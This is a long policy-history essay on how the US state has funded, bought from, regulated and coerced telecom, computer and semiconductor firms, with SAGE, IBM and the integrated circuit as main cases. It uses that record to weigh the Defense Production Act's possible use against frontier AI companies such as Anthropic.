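# National security and the telecom, computing and chip industries as precedents for frontier AI

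## How a state's security interest reaches private technology firms

The US government has intervened in the telephone, computer and semiconductor industries for security reasons since the First World War. It has paid for research, bought early products, protected useful firms from antitrust suits, restricted exports and, in 1918, taken over the telephone network. It now faces frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and the few firms that build it. What does the state do to firms whose technology matters to national security? Is the record of telephones, computers and chips a guide to what will happen to AI firms?

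All four technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. The telephone company's laboratory developed the transistor because its long-distance network needed something better than relays and repeaters, and within a few years the armed forces were putting transistors into radar and missiles. A maker of dual-use products has customers besides the army, so the state cannot simply treat it as an arsenal. The state has to pay the firm, bargain with it or compel it, and the choice depends a good deal on how badly each side needs the other.

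History is a limited guide here. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council study of federal support for computing, warns that a historian can trace the influence of federal money on an invention but cannot know how computing would have developed without it. It adds that a program may owe its success as much to particular people as to its budget. The precedents are also a biased sample, because computers and chips became famous by succeeding and few people cite the defense programs that failed.

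### The firms and the agencies

American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) ran most US telephone service for much of the twentieth century. It bought equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, and did its research at Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs). Together the three were the Bell System. Bell Labs invented the transistor, the basic component of modern chips, in late 1947.

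IBM, which became the dominant computer maker, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others in the 1950s on SAGE, the Air Force's computerized air-defense system. Many of the industry's pioneers learned their trade on that project. Texas Instruments, which entered semiconductors from other lines of business, produced the first commercially successful transistor in 1954. In 1958 its engineer Jack Kilby invented the integrated circuit, which puts multiple transistors on a single chip. Engineers who had quit working for William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, founded Fairchild, a young rival of Texas Instruments in California.

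Among government agencies, the Defense Department has been the main buyer and a large funder of research. Its research agency, DARPA (ARPA in some periods), paid for the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. The Commerce Department issues export licenses for dual-use goods, and its regulations determine which defense orders a company may turn down.

Leading American AI firms such as OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic built their products for commercial customers before the military became an important customer.

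### Seven channels

A state's security interest can reach such firms in at least seven ways.

- Research money: the state pays for work whose commercial payoff is distant or uncertain, gets knowledge and trained people, and may leave a whole industry with techniques that no single firm would have paid for.
- Procurement: the state buys products early and in quantity, gets equipment, and may give new firms the volume they need to cut costs and reach civilian buyers.
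- Protection from antitrust: the state lets a large firm stay whole or settle cheaply, gets to keep a supplier it trusts, and may hold that firm's competitors back for years.
- Consortia: the state shares the cost of joint research among rivals, gets a stronger domestic supply base, and may favor the members over everybody else.
- Export control: the state grants a license or withholds it, gets a delay in what other countries can do, and may cost its own firms sales that foreign makers then pick up.
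- Access for intelligence and military use: the state offers contracts, legal cover or a threat, gets a network or product for secret or military work, and may split the market between firms that cooperate and firms that refuse.
- Ownership: the state puts in money or takes control, gets a direct say in what the firm does, and may scare off private investors.

Procurement, strictly, means the government buying finished products rather than paying for research, and the two kinds of money can go to different firms. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, reports that new firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received only 22 percent of federal semiconductor research contracts in 1959 but made 63 percent of the industry's sales. Established electronics companies got most of the research money, but purchase contracts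 frequently went to the new firms. Mowery judges that these purchases shaped the industry at least as much as the research funding did.

The "federal share" of an industry can mean the percentage of its sales that comes from the federal government or the percentage of its research spending that does. The two can differ widely, so either one alone can be badly misleading about how much the industry depends on Washington. In the late 1950s, federal money paid for nearly 25 percent of the semiconductor industry's research. In 1962, government buyers took 100 percent of integrated-circuit shipments.

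Much of the case for public research money rests on spillovers, the benefits that others get from one party's research or production without paying for them. In a standard example, magnetic-core memories from the SAGE project came to be used in computers throughout the industry. Mowery observes that spillovers in electronics once ran from defense to civilian products but now frequently run the other way. A military buyer then gets better technology for less money but has less say over what engineers work on. If it worries about depending on one supplier, it can insist on a second source, a rival firm with the license or know-how to make the same part.

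An antitrust suit can end in a consent decree, a court order on terms the two sides have negotiated, as AT&T's did in 1956. It can also lead to divestiture, the forced separation of part of a company. Opponents of such remedies have argued that national security requires keeping the country's largest technology firms intact, and this argument has returned with AI. Sitaraman and Pascal's *The National Security Case for Public AI* describes the current version, which holds that the United States must depend on its leading companies to stay ahead of China, so anything that restrains them, including antitrust enforcement, helps China win. Sitaraman and Pascal reject this argument and contend that relying on dominant firms without rules on market structure is itself a security risk.

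An export control requires a government license before a product, technology or service goes to certain countries or users. How well it works depends on foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer refused by one country can get an equivalent product elsewhere. The valuable part of an AI system is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Weights are harder to control than chips, which customs officers can stop, because weights are a file that a thief can copy.

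Classified use means using a product on secret government networks or for secret tasks. Outsiders, and often the maker, cannot fully observe it, so any promise about how the military will use a product is hard to check.

Nationalization, the transfer of a firm's ownership or operation to the state, is the most extreme form of state control, and some writers now propose it for AI firms. Soft nationalization is a looser term, with no agreed threshold, for growing state control through contracts, licenses, security rules or minority stakes while the firm stays private. Sitaraman and Pascal instead want the government to build and run its own data centers and models alongside the private ones, and to regulate the private firms somewhat as it regulates utilities.

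### What the Defense Production Act can order

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets the president put defense orders first and direct the allocation of some goods and services. People arguing about AI cite it frequently, often as if it let the president do anything to a company.

The original Act, which Congress passed for the Korean War, came closer to that. Among other things, it allowed the president to requisition property, set wage ceilings and settle labor disputes. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), these three powers lapsed in April and June of 1953. Three of the Act's original seven titles remain in force.

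Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the government the power to compel companies. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers granted in the same sentence of the statute. The first, priority, lets the government require a company to fill a defense order before its other orders. An AI firm would provide the same model everyone else gets, but handle government requests first. Officials use this power routinely, including for software, and its legality is well established.

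The other power lets the president make a company accept a contract in the first place, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. The government used it to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Presidents have otherwise rarely used it, so courts have had little occasion to define its limits. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein draws on, notes that some federal agencies think they can force a company to supply things it does not ordinarily make. Baker argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and did not. The Commerce Department's own regulation lets a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

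The Act's application to AI depends on this point. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, whose contract barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Some experts told the Associated Press that such a use of the Act would be unprecedented. The government could argue that Claude without those restrictions is the same product on different terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein finds neither argument decisive but thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation arguably favors the government. An order to retrain the model to remove restraints that Anthropic had trained into it would be much harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the order would raise the unsettled free-speech question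 of whether training choices are a form of expression. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat for a different measure by the end of that week, so the episode produced no ruling on these questions. Such a threat can still work without a ruling if the company would rather settle than test the law in court.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I also requires the president to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Computing power might meet that description in a shortage, but it is less obvious how a contract clause would.

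Title III of the Defense Production Act allows loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production that national defense requires. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, most of it for the pandemic, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027. Officials of both parties have interpreted "national defense" broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists $42 million for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, up to $50 million for power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia, and up to $425 million for upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants. The Biden administration used Title III for clean energy, over the objections of some members of Congress. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for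 the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the law "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention." Grabow is a critic of the law, but these projects support the description, and if a regional power line qualifies, it is hard to see why an AI data center would not.

Title VII contains definitions and various powers, including the power to demand information from businesses. President Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, that required AI developers to report on their training runs, their model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Title VII also allows companies to make voluntary agreements that might otherwise violate antitrust law, as The Conference Board explains. Rival AI firms could in principle use this provision to coordinate on security, with the government's approval.

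Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) reports at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and a lapse in October and November 2025. A stopgap funding law of September 2, 2026 extends the Act only to December 11, the date given in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). A House bill would renew the Act to 2031, limit its use for buying stakes in companies, and restrict Title I priority orders to a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The committee in charge approved the bill 41–0 in April. The proposed limit on Title I may be weaker than it looks, because the president decides whether to declare a national emergency.

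### Three tests

A telephone monopoly in 1950 and an AI company in 2026 can be compared by asking the same questions about the state and the firm in each case: which depends on the other for money, which has the technical knowledge, and which decides how the product is used.

Government spending is the easiest form of influence to measure. A government that buys most of an industry's output can steer the industry through its purchases alone. Between 1962 and 1978, the government share of integrated-circuit shipments fell from 100 percent to 10 percent, and over the longer run the Defense Department's influence on the direction of the technology shrank considerably. Sales figures can mislead, though, because they don't show how much the military depends on a firm. A firm that earns a small part of its revenue from the military can afford to stop selling to it, which leaves the military without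 a supplier if nobody else makes an equivalent product.

A state's security interest can also extend to what a private firm knows. In June 1948 Bell Labs gave senior military researchers a private demonstration of the transistor, partly, Mowery writes, to find out whether they would insist on classifying it. Bell Labs had developed the device without direct Defense Department funding, but its managers still feared that secrecy would shut them out of civilian markets. The military could have restricted who learned about the transistor, but it did not demand classification. The state's own expertise also affects what it can do as a buyer. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that years of contracting out have drained the government of technical staff, and that it needs its own AI specialists partly to judge what companies sell it.

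AI seems to differ most from a component in how much control the seller can keep over its use. A military that buys a transistor can put it in a missile without asking the manufacturer. An AI firm that runs its model on its own computers can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse some requests and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. In January 2026 Hegseth directed that all Defense Department AI contracts adopt "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Under that language, the limits would be set by the law and the department's interpretation of it.

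## Defense money and the first computers

The federal government supplied roughly three-quarters of the money for electronic computing in the United States between 1945 and about 1960, according to the National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999), a chapter of *Funding a Revolution*. Most of the funding agencies had security reasons. The Army wanted artillery firing tables, the Navy wanted to break codes, the Atomic Energy Commission was designing nuclear weapons, and the Air Force feared Soviet bombers. None of them set out to create a computer industry, and no central office coordinated them.

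### ENIAC and its inventors' company

ENIAC is usually considered the first fully electronic digital computer in the United States. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, of the University of Pennsylvania, designed it to calculate firing tables. Mauchly proposed it to the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in August 1942 and got no response. When he tried again the next spring, the Army signed a contract within six weeks. Flamm's *Military Roots* (1988) suggests that the Army acted because it had lost the engineers it was relying on for an electronic calculator. They worked at National Cash Register (NCR), an office-machine maker, and the Navy took them for codebreaking at the end of 1942 over the Army's protests. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since Flamm infers it from the dates.

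The Army went ahead with ENIAC against the advice of Vannevar Bush, head of the government's wartime research office, and his colleagues, who thought electronic parts too unreliable for this kind of work. The machine had almost 18,000 vacuum tubes, cost almost $800,000 and was not ready for testing until November 1945, after the war ended. Its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Private investors had little reason to follow the Army's example. Howard Aiken, who had designed a large calculating machine at Harvard, predicted that there would never be enough work for more than one or two such computers.

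Operators had to rewire ENIAC for each new problem. The team's next design, EDVAC, kept its instructions in memory, as computers still do. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote up the idea in 1945, and his report circulated so widely that the Army's patent lawyers ruled that the main concepts were in the public domain, free for anyone to use.

Security policy had helped to create Eckert and Mauchly's technology, but they struggled for money after leaving the university in 1946 to build computers for business. They agreed to build a small computer for Northrop, an aircraft company, for a fixed $100,000 and spent $278,000 on it. In 1948 their company failed a security clearance, and an Air Force command withdrew its support for buying one of their machines. The government eventually cleared the company, but only after it had lost its chance at several important contracts. The clearance problem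 contributed to the company's failure, and in 1950 they sold it to Remington Rand, a maker of typewriters and other office machines. The Census Bureau received their first UNIVAC computer a year later, and Remington Rand built 46 in all.

### The Navy's private codebreaking supplier

In 1945, the Navy's codebreaking engineers wanted to go home and refused its offer of civil service jobs. The Navy asked NCR to keep building codebreaking machines, but NCR preferred its profitable office business and declined. Two reserve officers then proposed a private company that would do the work under contract. Seventeen companies declined to invest before the officers found a backer with Navy connections.

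Engineering Research Associates (ERA) was founded in St. Paul, Minnesota, in January 1946. Forty of the 51 members of its founding technical group came from the Navy's codebreaking unit in Washington. The new firm was legally ineligible for large government contracts, so the Navy got around this by giving noncompetitive contracts to ERA and an established sister firm under the same management. When ERA qualified on its own, the owners dissolved the sister firm.

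At first ERA built machines for particular codes. In 1947 the Navy ordered a general-purpose computer, Atlas, hoping that one programmable machine could replace many single-purpose ones. The Navy gave ERA's engineers access to reports from other government computer projects, and the engineers borrowed heavily from them. ERA delivered Atlas in December 1950, and a year later the Navy let the company sell a commercial version. According to Flamm, ERA accounted for an estimated 80 percent of the dollar value of all computers sold in the United States through 1952.

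ERA still could not stay independent, and Remington Rand bought it in 1952. ERA was used to a customer who told it what to build, and it offered its first commercial model with no documentation, no operating system and little besides paper tape for getting data in or out. *New Engineering Companies and the Evolution of The United States Computer Industry* (Norberg, 1993) compares ERA with IBM and with Eckert and Mauchly's company. ERA could draw on the Navy, and IBM on its profits from punched-card tabulating machines, while Eckert and Mauchly had neither. Norberg thinks a contract to develop storage drums for IBM might have kept ERA independent, but IBM decided to do the work itself.

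### Orders for the IBM 701, LARC and Stretch

IBM's managers saw no commercial market for computers in the late 1940s. Thomas Watson Jr., the son of the company's head, disagreed, and IBM had an experimental machine under way by the end of 1949. He based his case on the government's computing needs during the Korean War. IBM staff surveyed those needs in 1950, and Watson persuaded his father that there was enough demand for about twenty machines. IBM called the product the Defense Calculator and later the 701.

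IBM paid for the 701's development itself because it expected government sales. The nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had each promised to take at least one. The 701 rented for $20,000 a month, compared with around $300 for other IBM machines. IBM had built nineteen by 1954, and nearly all the orders came from military installations and defense contractors. According to *Computing the American Way* (Haigh, 2009), a federal agency, the National Production Authority, decided which customers would get their machines first.

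A similar promise helped the 650, a smaller and cheaper computer that IBM announced in 1953. IBM forecast sales of 250, and its Washington office pledged to sell 50 of those to the government. The company eventually sold about 1,800. The pledge covered less than 3 percent of that total, so the final sales figure understates how much it mattered when IBM was deciding whether to build the 650.

The nuclear laboratories also drove advances in the most expensive computers. In 1955 Livermore commissioned a supercomputer called LARC from Remington Rand. It had required bidders to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes, which advanced the state of the art. IBM began Stretch for Los Alamos in 1956 and installed it in 1961, using improved memories it had developed with money from the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking agency. IBM built seven more, and half of the Stretch computers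 it sold went to nuclear weapons work. The Atomic Energy Commission kept buying the fastest machines available, including some whose development it had not funded, which gave designers a fairly dependable first customer.

### Whirlwind's growing bill

Whirlwind began as a flight simulator. In 1944 the Navy gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $75,000 to study a machine that could imitate any aircraft, and then approved $875,000 to develop it. Jay Forrester, the graduate student in charge, planned to use analog equipment, which represents numbers as physical quantities such as the rotation of a shaft. This equipment was too slow to respond to a pilot in real time. In October 1945 his group learned about ENIAC at a conference and soon switched to a digital design. By the spring of 1946 the group planned to build a general-purpose computer with a simulator attached, for about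 $2.4 million.

In 1948 the project passed to the mathematics branch of the Office of Naval Research, which was paying for most of the country's computer projects. MIT requested almost $1.5 million for fiscal 1949, about 80 percent of the office's budget for mathematics research. The National Research Council puts the share at nearly 65 percent, which roughly matches the $1.2 million MIT actually received. Von Neumann's computer at Princeton, another of the office's ambitious projects, was projected to cost about $650,000 in total.

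MIT defended Whirlwind by proposing bigger uses for it. Forrester's group described a fifteen-year, $2 billion program of military computing, from air traffic control to missile guidance. The Navy cut Whirlwind's budget to $750,000 for fiscal 1950 and planned to cut it to $250,000 the year after. A review panel concluded in 1950 that the computer lacked a suitable mission, which was a fair criticism because hardly anyone mentioned the flight simulator any more.

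By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. George Valley, an MIT physicist who was leading an Air Force committee on defense against bombers, realized that a computer built to respond in real time could track aircraft from radar reports. The Air Force paid about $600,000 of the roughly $900,000 that Whirlwind spent in fiscal 1951. Over the life of the project, it paid $13.8 million and the Navy paid $3.6 million. Whirlwind's survival is hard to credit to anyone's foresight, because the Navy's cut might well have ended the project if the Soviet test had come two or three years later.

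Forrester's group had meanwhile been working on Whirlwind's worst technical problem, its memory. The machine stored data as electric charges in tubes that were expensive, held little and kept failing. In 1949 Forrester started work on magnetic-core memory, which uses small rings of magnetic material. Each ring stores a 0 or a 1, depending on the direction in which it is magnetized, and the computer can access any ring directly. An Wang at Harvard and Jan Rajchman at the electronics company RCA had similar ideas at about the same time, but Flamm judges Forrester's technically superior. The group demonstrated a prototype in late 1951. By 1953 cores had replaced all of Whirlwind's old memory, with an access time of nine millionths of a second, and they remained the usual form of computer memory until the early 1970s.

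### SAGE

The Air Force's system was called SAGE, for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to design it. SAGE had 23 direction centers, each with two computers, one running and one on standby. The computers took in reports from more than a hundred sources, mostly radars on land, ships and aircraft, and showed the results on screens where operators could identify each plane. *IBM in the Computer Era* describes each installation as filling half an acre, weighing 250 tons and containing 55,000 vacuum tubes.

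IBM made 56 computers for SAGE and earned more than $500 million. Between 7,000 and 8,000 of its employees worked on the project at the peak. Burroughs handled communications between the sites, Western Electric worked on the buildings, and System Development Corporation, a nonprofit that split off from the RAND Corporation, wrote the software.

The first SAGE center opened in 1958 and the last in 1963, at an estimated total cost of $8 billion to $12 billion. On those estimates, IBM's computers accounted for only about 4 to 6 percent of the total. The system worked, but after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American planners worried more about missiles than bombers, and SAGE was out of date by the time it was complete. Its centers kept running into the mid-1980s, though with less urgency. SAGE looks like a poor bargain as air defense, so the case for it now depends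 largely on what it did for the computer industry.

### Was SAGE half of IBM?

More than half of IBM's electronic data processing revenue in the 1950s came from Air Force contracts, according to a 1983 economic history of IBM by Franklin Fisher, James McKie and Richard Mancke. That figure excludes IBM's large business in punched-card machines, and it includes money from a program for the B-52 bomber as well as from SAGE. The often-repeated claim that SAGE provided half of IBM's revenue in the 1950s is probably a garbled version of it.

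Figures from the historian Emerson Pugh, which Haigh reports, support this. During the 1950s IBM took in $792 million from SAGE and its other military computer contracts, and $705 million from its general-purpose computers. Military contracts therefore made up about 53 percent of its computer revenue. SAGE alone, at a little over $500 million, would be roughly a third of that revenue, and probably somewhat less, because deliveries continued until 1963.

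Pugh also reports that SAGE brought in 80 percent of IBM's revenue from stored-program computers between 1952 and 1955. The figure is correct but easy to misread, because the Air Force paid for its machines up front, while ordinary customers rented theirs and paid over several years. Nineteen 701s rented at $20,000 a month would bring in only about $4.6 million a year. SAGE dominated IBM's early computer income, but revenue from those four years does not capture how the rental business was growing. The up-front payments were still valuable to IBM, whose head hated borrowing.

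### How the knowledge spread

Much of the programming expertise spread as people changed jobs. By the time System Development Corporation left RAND in 1956, it was larger than the rest of the organization. Air Force pay scales made it hard for the new company to compete on salaries, and it decided not to try. It treated training programmers for other employers as part of its job. By 1963 it had trained more than 10,000 people, of whom 6,000 had left for other businesses. Universities could not have done this at the time because computer science barely existed as a subject.

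MIT licensed core memory to IBM, RCA, General Electric, Burroughs, NCR and several other companies. Royalties from nongovernment sales came to $25 million, more than the $17.4 million the Navy and Air Force together had spent on Whirlwind, though the money went to MIT rather than the taxpayer. Kenneth Olsen, who had worked on Whirlwind, helped found Digital Equipment Corporation in 1957 and later said the company was based entirely on Whirlwind technology.

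IBM used its SAGE experience in SABRE, the reservation system it developed with American Airlines. Like SAGE, SABRE had to take in information over telephone lines from many places and keep a central record up to date. According to Norberg, ERA's engineers had proposed airline reservations as one use for their magnetic drums in the 1940s, but ERA had little success selling the idea. By the time IBM worked on SABRE, it had already built a network of this kind at the Air Force's expense.

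The American armed forces also spread computer designs on purpose. Mowery contrasts this with the secrecy of the British and Soviet militaries, and suggests that American officers thought they would need a broad industry and research base to make use of computers at all. Britain had ten improved Colossus codebreaking machines running by the end of the war, and kept the details secret until the 1970s. Working drawings of von Neumann's Princeton design, which the Army and Navy helped pay for, went to five other research centers. Engineers elsewhere, including in Moscow, copied it too. A survey of computing that ERA wrote for the Navy was published as a book in 1950 and in Russian translation two years later. Officials who wanted to build a domestic industry quickly had to accept that the Soviet Union would learn from the same publications.

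IBM's importance to air defense did not protect it from antitrust law. From 1952, the Justice Department investigated IBM's monopoly in punched cards, and in 1956 the company signed a consent decree that made its patents available to other companies at low royalties. Haigh points out that the government had done more than any other customer to create the punched card monopoly.

### When business demand overtook the state

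The commercial computer industry could support itself by the early 1960s. IBM's System/360, introduced in 1964, made computers a normal purchase for large businesses. Federal research funding continued, and the amount IBM received kept growing even as the federal share fell. The shares below measure different things, so they do not form a single trend.

| What the federal share measures | Period | Share | Source |
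|---|---|---|---|
| All funding in the computer field | 1950s | About 75% | National Research Council |
| Computer research at seven firms, including IBM | 1949–1959 | 59% | Mowery |
| IBM's research and development | 1950s | More than 50% | National Research Council |
| IBM's research and development | 1963 | About 35% | National Research Council |
| Computers installed in the United States | 1966 | At most 10% | Mowery |
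| Sales of the most powerful class of computers | 1972 | More than 40% | Mowery |

The last two rows show that the government had become a minor customer for ordinary computers but was still the largest single reason to build very fast ones.

In 1962 DARPA, founded after Sputnik, opened an Information Processing Techniques Office. President Kennedy had asked for better systems for commanding the armed forces, but DARPA's director, Jack Ruina, wanted the office to work on basic problems in computing instead. Its first head was J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people to work with computers interactively. Ruina was busy with missile defense and largely left him alone.

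The office had $15 million in 1965, far more than the Office of Naval Research could spend on computing. DARPA could commit money several years ahead and accept proposals it had not asked for. Licklider chose his successor, and the office kept to his general vision under several directors as its emphasis moved to graphics and then to networks. The research it paid for included time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once and became a standard feature of 1970s minicomputers. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) attributes much of the success of such programs to their patience, and notes that DARPA encouraged researchers to publish. Licklider's office supported the field more or less directly, unlike SAGE, which had trained an industry as a side effect of building a weapon system.

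A defense budget seems to have made this politically easier. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, also tried to become a computing center after the war. It built SEAC, the first stored-program computer in regular operation in the United States, for about $188,000 and steered contracts toward small new firms. In 1953 the incoming Eisenhower administration, which thought the bureau was meddling in the market, used a quarrel over a battery additive to break up its research program. The bureau lost about half its budget, including the military transfers that paid for most of its computer work.

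### Military project or office machine?

Haigh calls the office-machine industry "far and away" the most important ancestor of the American computer industry. Four of the eight companies that dominated computing in the 1960s, IBM, Burroughs, NCR and Remington Rand, had been selling machines to offices for decades. *Chromium Plated Tabulator*, another of Haigh's studies, finds that routine clerical work overtook scientific calculation as the main use of computers in the mid-1950s. This shift favored the office-machine companies, because a company that already handled a customer's payroll on punched cards was well placed to sell that customer a computer.

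Mowery gives federal money a large role but accepts much of this. He attributes IBM's growing dominance in the late 1950s partly to the marketing and manufacturing skills it had built as an office-equipment maker. Printers and disk drives, for instance, needed fast, precise moving parts, which workers at IBM's old tabulator factory in Endicott, New York, knew how to make.

ERA's fate is good evidence for Haigh's argument. The company had military money, excellent engineers and, for a few years, most of the market, but no experience selling to offices. General Electric also had plenty of defense work and still failed in computers. Military contracts were evidently not enough to make a firm succeed in the computer business.

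Defense money affected when companies entered the computer business and what their machines could do. IBM had an experimental computer before the Korean War but no approved product, and a survey of government demand led it to build the 701. Real-time computing came out of the Whirlwind and SAGE projects, which cost more than any office-machine maker would have paid. The two firms founded in the 1950s that Haigh counts as real successes, Digital Equipment and Control Data, also had military roots. Control Data's head, William Norris, had been a Navy codebreaker and a founder of ERA. Both firms avoided competing directly with IBM for ordinary business customers.

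Computers would probably have reached offices without the Cold War. Eckert and Mauchly were negotiating with the Prudential insurance company in 1947, and their UNIVAC attracted business customers before IBM delivered its first 701. We can only guess how many years later computers would have arrived and whether American firms would have led.

The government also helped build the office-machine business. In the early 1930s it provided only 1 or 2 percent of IBM's revenue. Then the Social Security Act of 1935 required records on millions of workers, and by 1937 IBM had supplied the program with more than 400 tabulators and 1,200 keypunches. IBM's revenue more than doubled between 1935 and 1940. So Haigh's account reduces the military's importance more than the state's.

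Both accounts fit Mowery's point that federal influence was strongest in the first years, when the government supplied most of the money and there were few private buyers, and weakened as commercial sales grew. Frontier AI firms raise their own capital and never went through a period in which the government was almost the only buyer.

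## Military buyers and the first integrated circuits

The government was almost the only buyer of integrated circuits at first, but only for about three years. Federal agencies agreed to buy the circuits before civilian customers wanted them, at prices those customers would not have paid. The agencies had not paid for the invention itself.

A purchase order shifts more of the risk of failure from the government to the firm than a research contract does. Under a research contract, officials choose a technical approach and a contractor in advance, and they pay for the work whether or not it succeeds. Under a purchase order, officials specify what the part has to do, and the firm decides how to make it and earns little or nothing if it fails. The prospect of large military orders, which Mowery compares to a prize, led Texas Instruments to spend its own money on a product that met military requirements.

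### The services backed other designs

In the 1950s, military equipment had so many separate components that something was often broken, and many failures happened in the connections between them. All three services paid for research on smaller and more reliable circuits. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) describes several of these programs. The Navy and the National Bureau of Standards spent about $5 million between 1950 and 1953 on Project Tinkertoy, which automated the assembly of small circuits. The project worked, but new ways of producing transistors had made it obsolete by the time it ended. The Army spent $26 million on miniature modules, mostly at RCA. The Air Force wanted "molecular electronics," solid devices that would do the work of a circuit without containing counterparts to its individual components.

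The integrated circuit did not fit any of these programs. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments realized that a circuit's other components, not only its transistors, could be made from semiconductor material. He demonstrated such a circuit on August 28, 1958, and two weeks later he had one on a single bar of germanium. Kilby built his circuits by hand, but Robert Noyce of Fairchild saw how to make them in quantity with the planar process, which Fairchild had developed for transistors. In this process, workers cover a silicon wafer with oxide, use a photographic mask to open holes in the oxide, and let impurities diffuse through the holes to form the components. These steps produce hundreds of circuits at once, and a metal layer on top connects each circuit's components. Noyce filed for a patent in July 1959.

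Texas Instruments knew what the armed forces wanted, and Slomovic thinks it had only the military in mind. Mowery argues that the company saw the commercial potential from the beginning, and cites a computer it built to show how many parts the new circuits could replace. The Computer History Museum's *1962* describes a computer that Texas Instruments built for the Air Force in 1961, which used 587 integrated circuits in place of 8,500 transistors and other components. If Mowery means this machine, it is weak evidence of civilian plans. The Air Force had also given the company a $1.15 million contract to develop its circuits, without giving up on molecular electronics.

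The research programs may even have hurt the firms that won them. Ran (2007), in *Defense Procurement Funding to Business Enterprises in the Development of U.S. Electronics*, cites a suggestion by Mowery and the economist Richard Nelson that RCA and Westinghouse fell behind in integrated circuits partly because of their military miniaturization projects. In 1959, new firms got little of the government's research money, according to Mowery's figures, but made 69 percent of semiconductor sales to the military. That was slightly more than their 63 percent share of all semiconductor sales, so the military was at least as open to new suppliers as other customers were.

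Besides funding research and buying semiconductors, the government paid for some of the work of learning to manufacture them reliably. By 1953 the Defense Department was funding pilot production lines for transistors at five companies. In 1956 the Army's Signal Corps committed $14 million to improving transistor production at twelve firms. The Signal Corps paid for the engineering, and the firms paid for the equipment and factory space.

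### Apollo and Minuteman II

The first integrated circuits were slow, replaced only a handful of components each and cost many times as much as the equivalent transistors. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm in 1960, decided not to use them in its System/360 computers. But their low weight and power consumption could justify the price in a spacecraft or missile.

MIT designed the guidance computer for NASA's Apollo moon program, and Raytheon built it. In 1962 MIT ordered sample circuits from both inventors' companies. According to EEJournal, Texas Instruments charged $1,000 each for 64 hand-built devices. Fairchild charged $29.10 each for a batch of 200 that April and repeatedly delivered from stock within days, while the Texas Instruments order had still not shipped. In December Eldon Hall, the computer's lead hardware designer, recommended replacing its separate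 transistors with integrated circuits.

Each Apollo computer used about 4,000 copies of the same simple logic circuit, so manufacturers in the new industry could concentrate on making one part well. According to the Computer History Museum, the project consumed 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each and was the largest user until the Minuteman II missile overtook it in 1965. At those prices, the circuits cost only $4 million to $6 million in total. NASA puts MIT's share at some 60 percent of the world's available integrated circuits by 1963. That may be right for the first months, but American firms shipped about $20 million worth in 1962 and 1963 together, and 60 percent of that would be about $12 million, at least twice the cost of all the Apollo circuits. The timing of Apollo's orders probably mattered more than their size.

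Texas Instruments won a contract in 1962 to design 22 custom circuits for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile, although the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success* gives the number as 13. Westinghouse and Clevite also developed circuits for the missile, while demand from the Apollo program attracted new manufacturers such as Philco. Slomovic credits the Air Force's and NASA's decisions to buy integrated circuits with moving them into large-scale production, and notes that both agencies took a considerable risk on an unfamiliar technology.

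### A shrinking share of a growing market

The figures below come from the economist John Tilton, as Slomovic reproduces them. Tilton estimated the federal figures for 1962 to 1964, and I calculated other customers' purchases by subtraction.

| Year | All shipments ($ million) | Federal purchases ($ million) | Other purchases ($ million) | Federal share of shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
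| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Federal purchases of integrated circuits rose every year, from $4 million to $115 million, but the federal share of the market fell by almost two-thirds because other demand grew from nothing to $197 million. By 1967 other buyers were spending more than the government, so manufacturers had more reason to consider computer companies when deciding what to design next.

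The exact shares are less certain than the trend. In 1965, the government's share of the market was 72 percent in Tilton's series but 55 percent in the one Mowery reports, though both use the same total of $79 million in shipments. Some customers may be classified differently in the two series.

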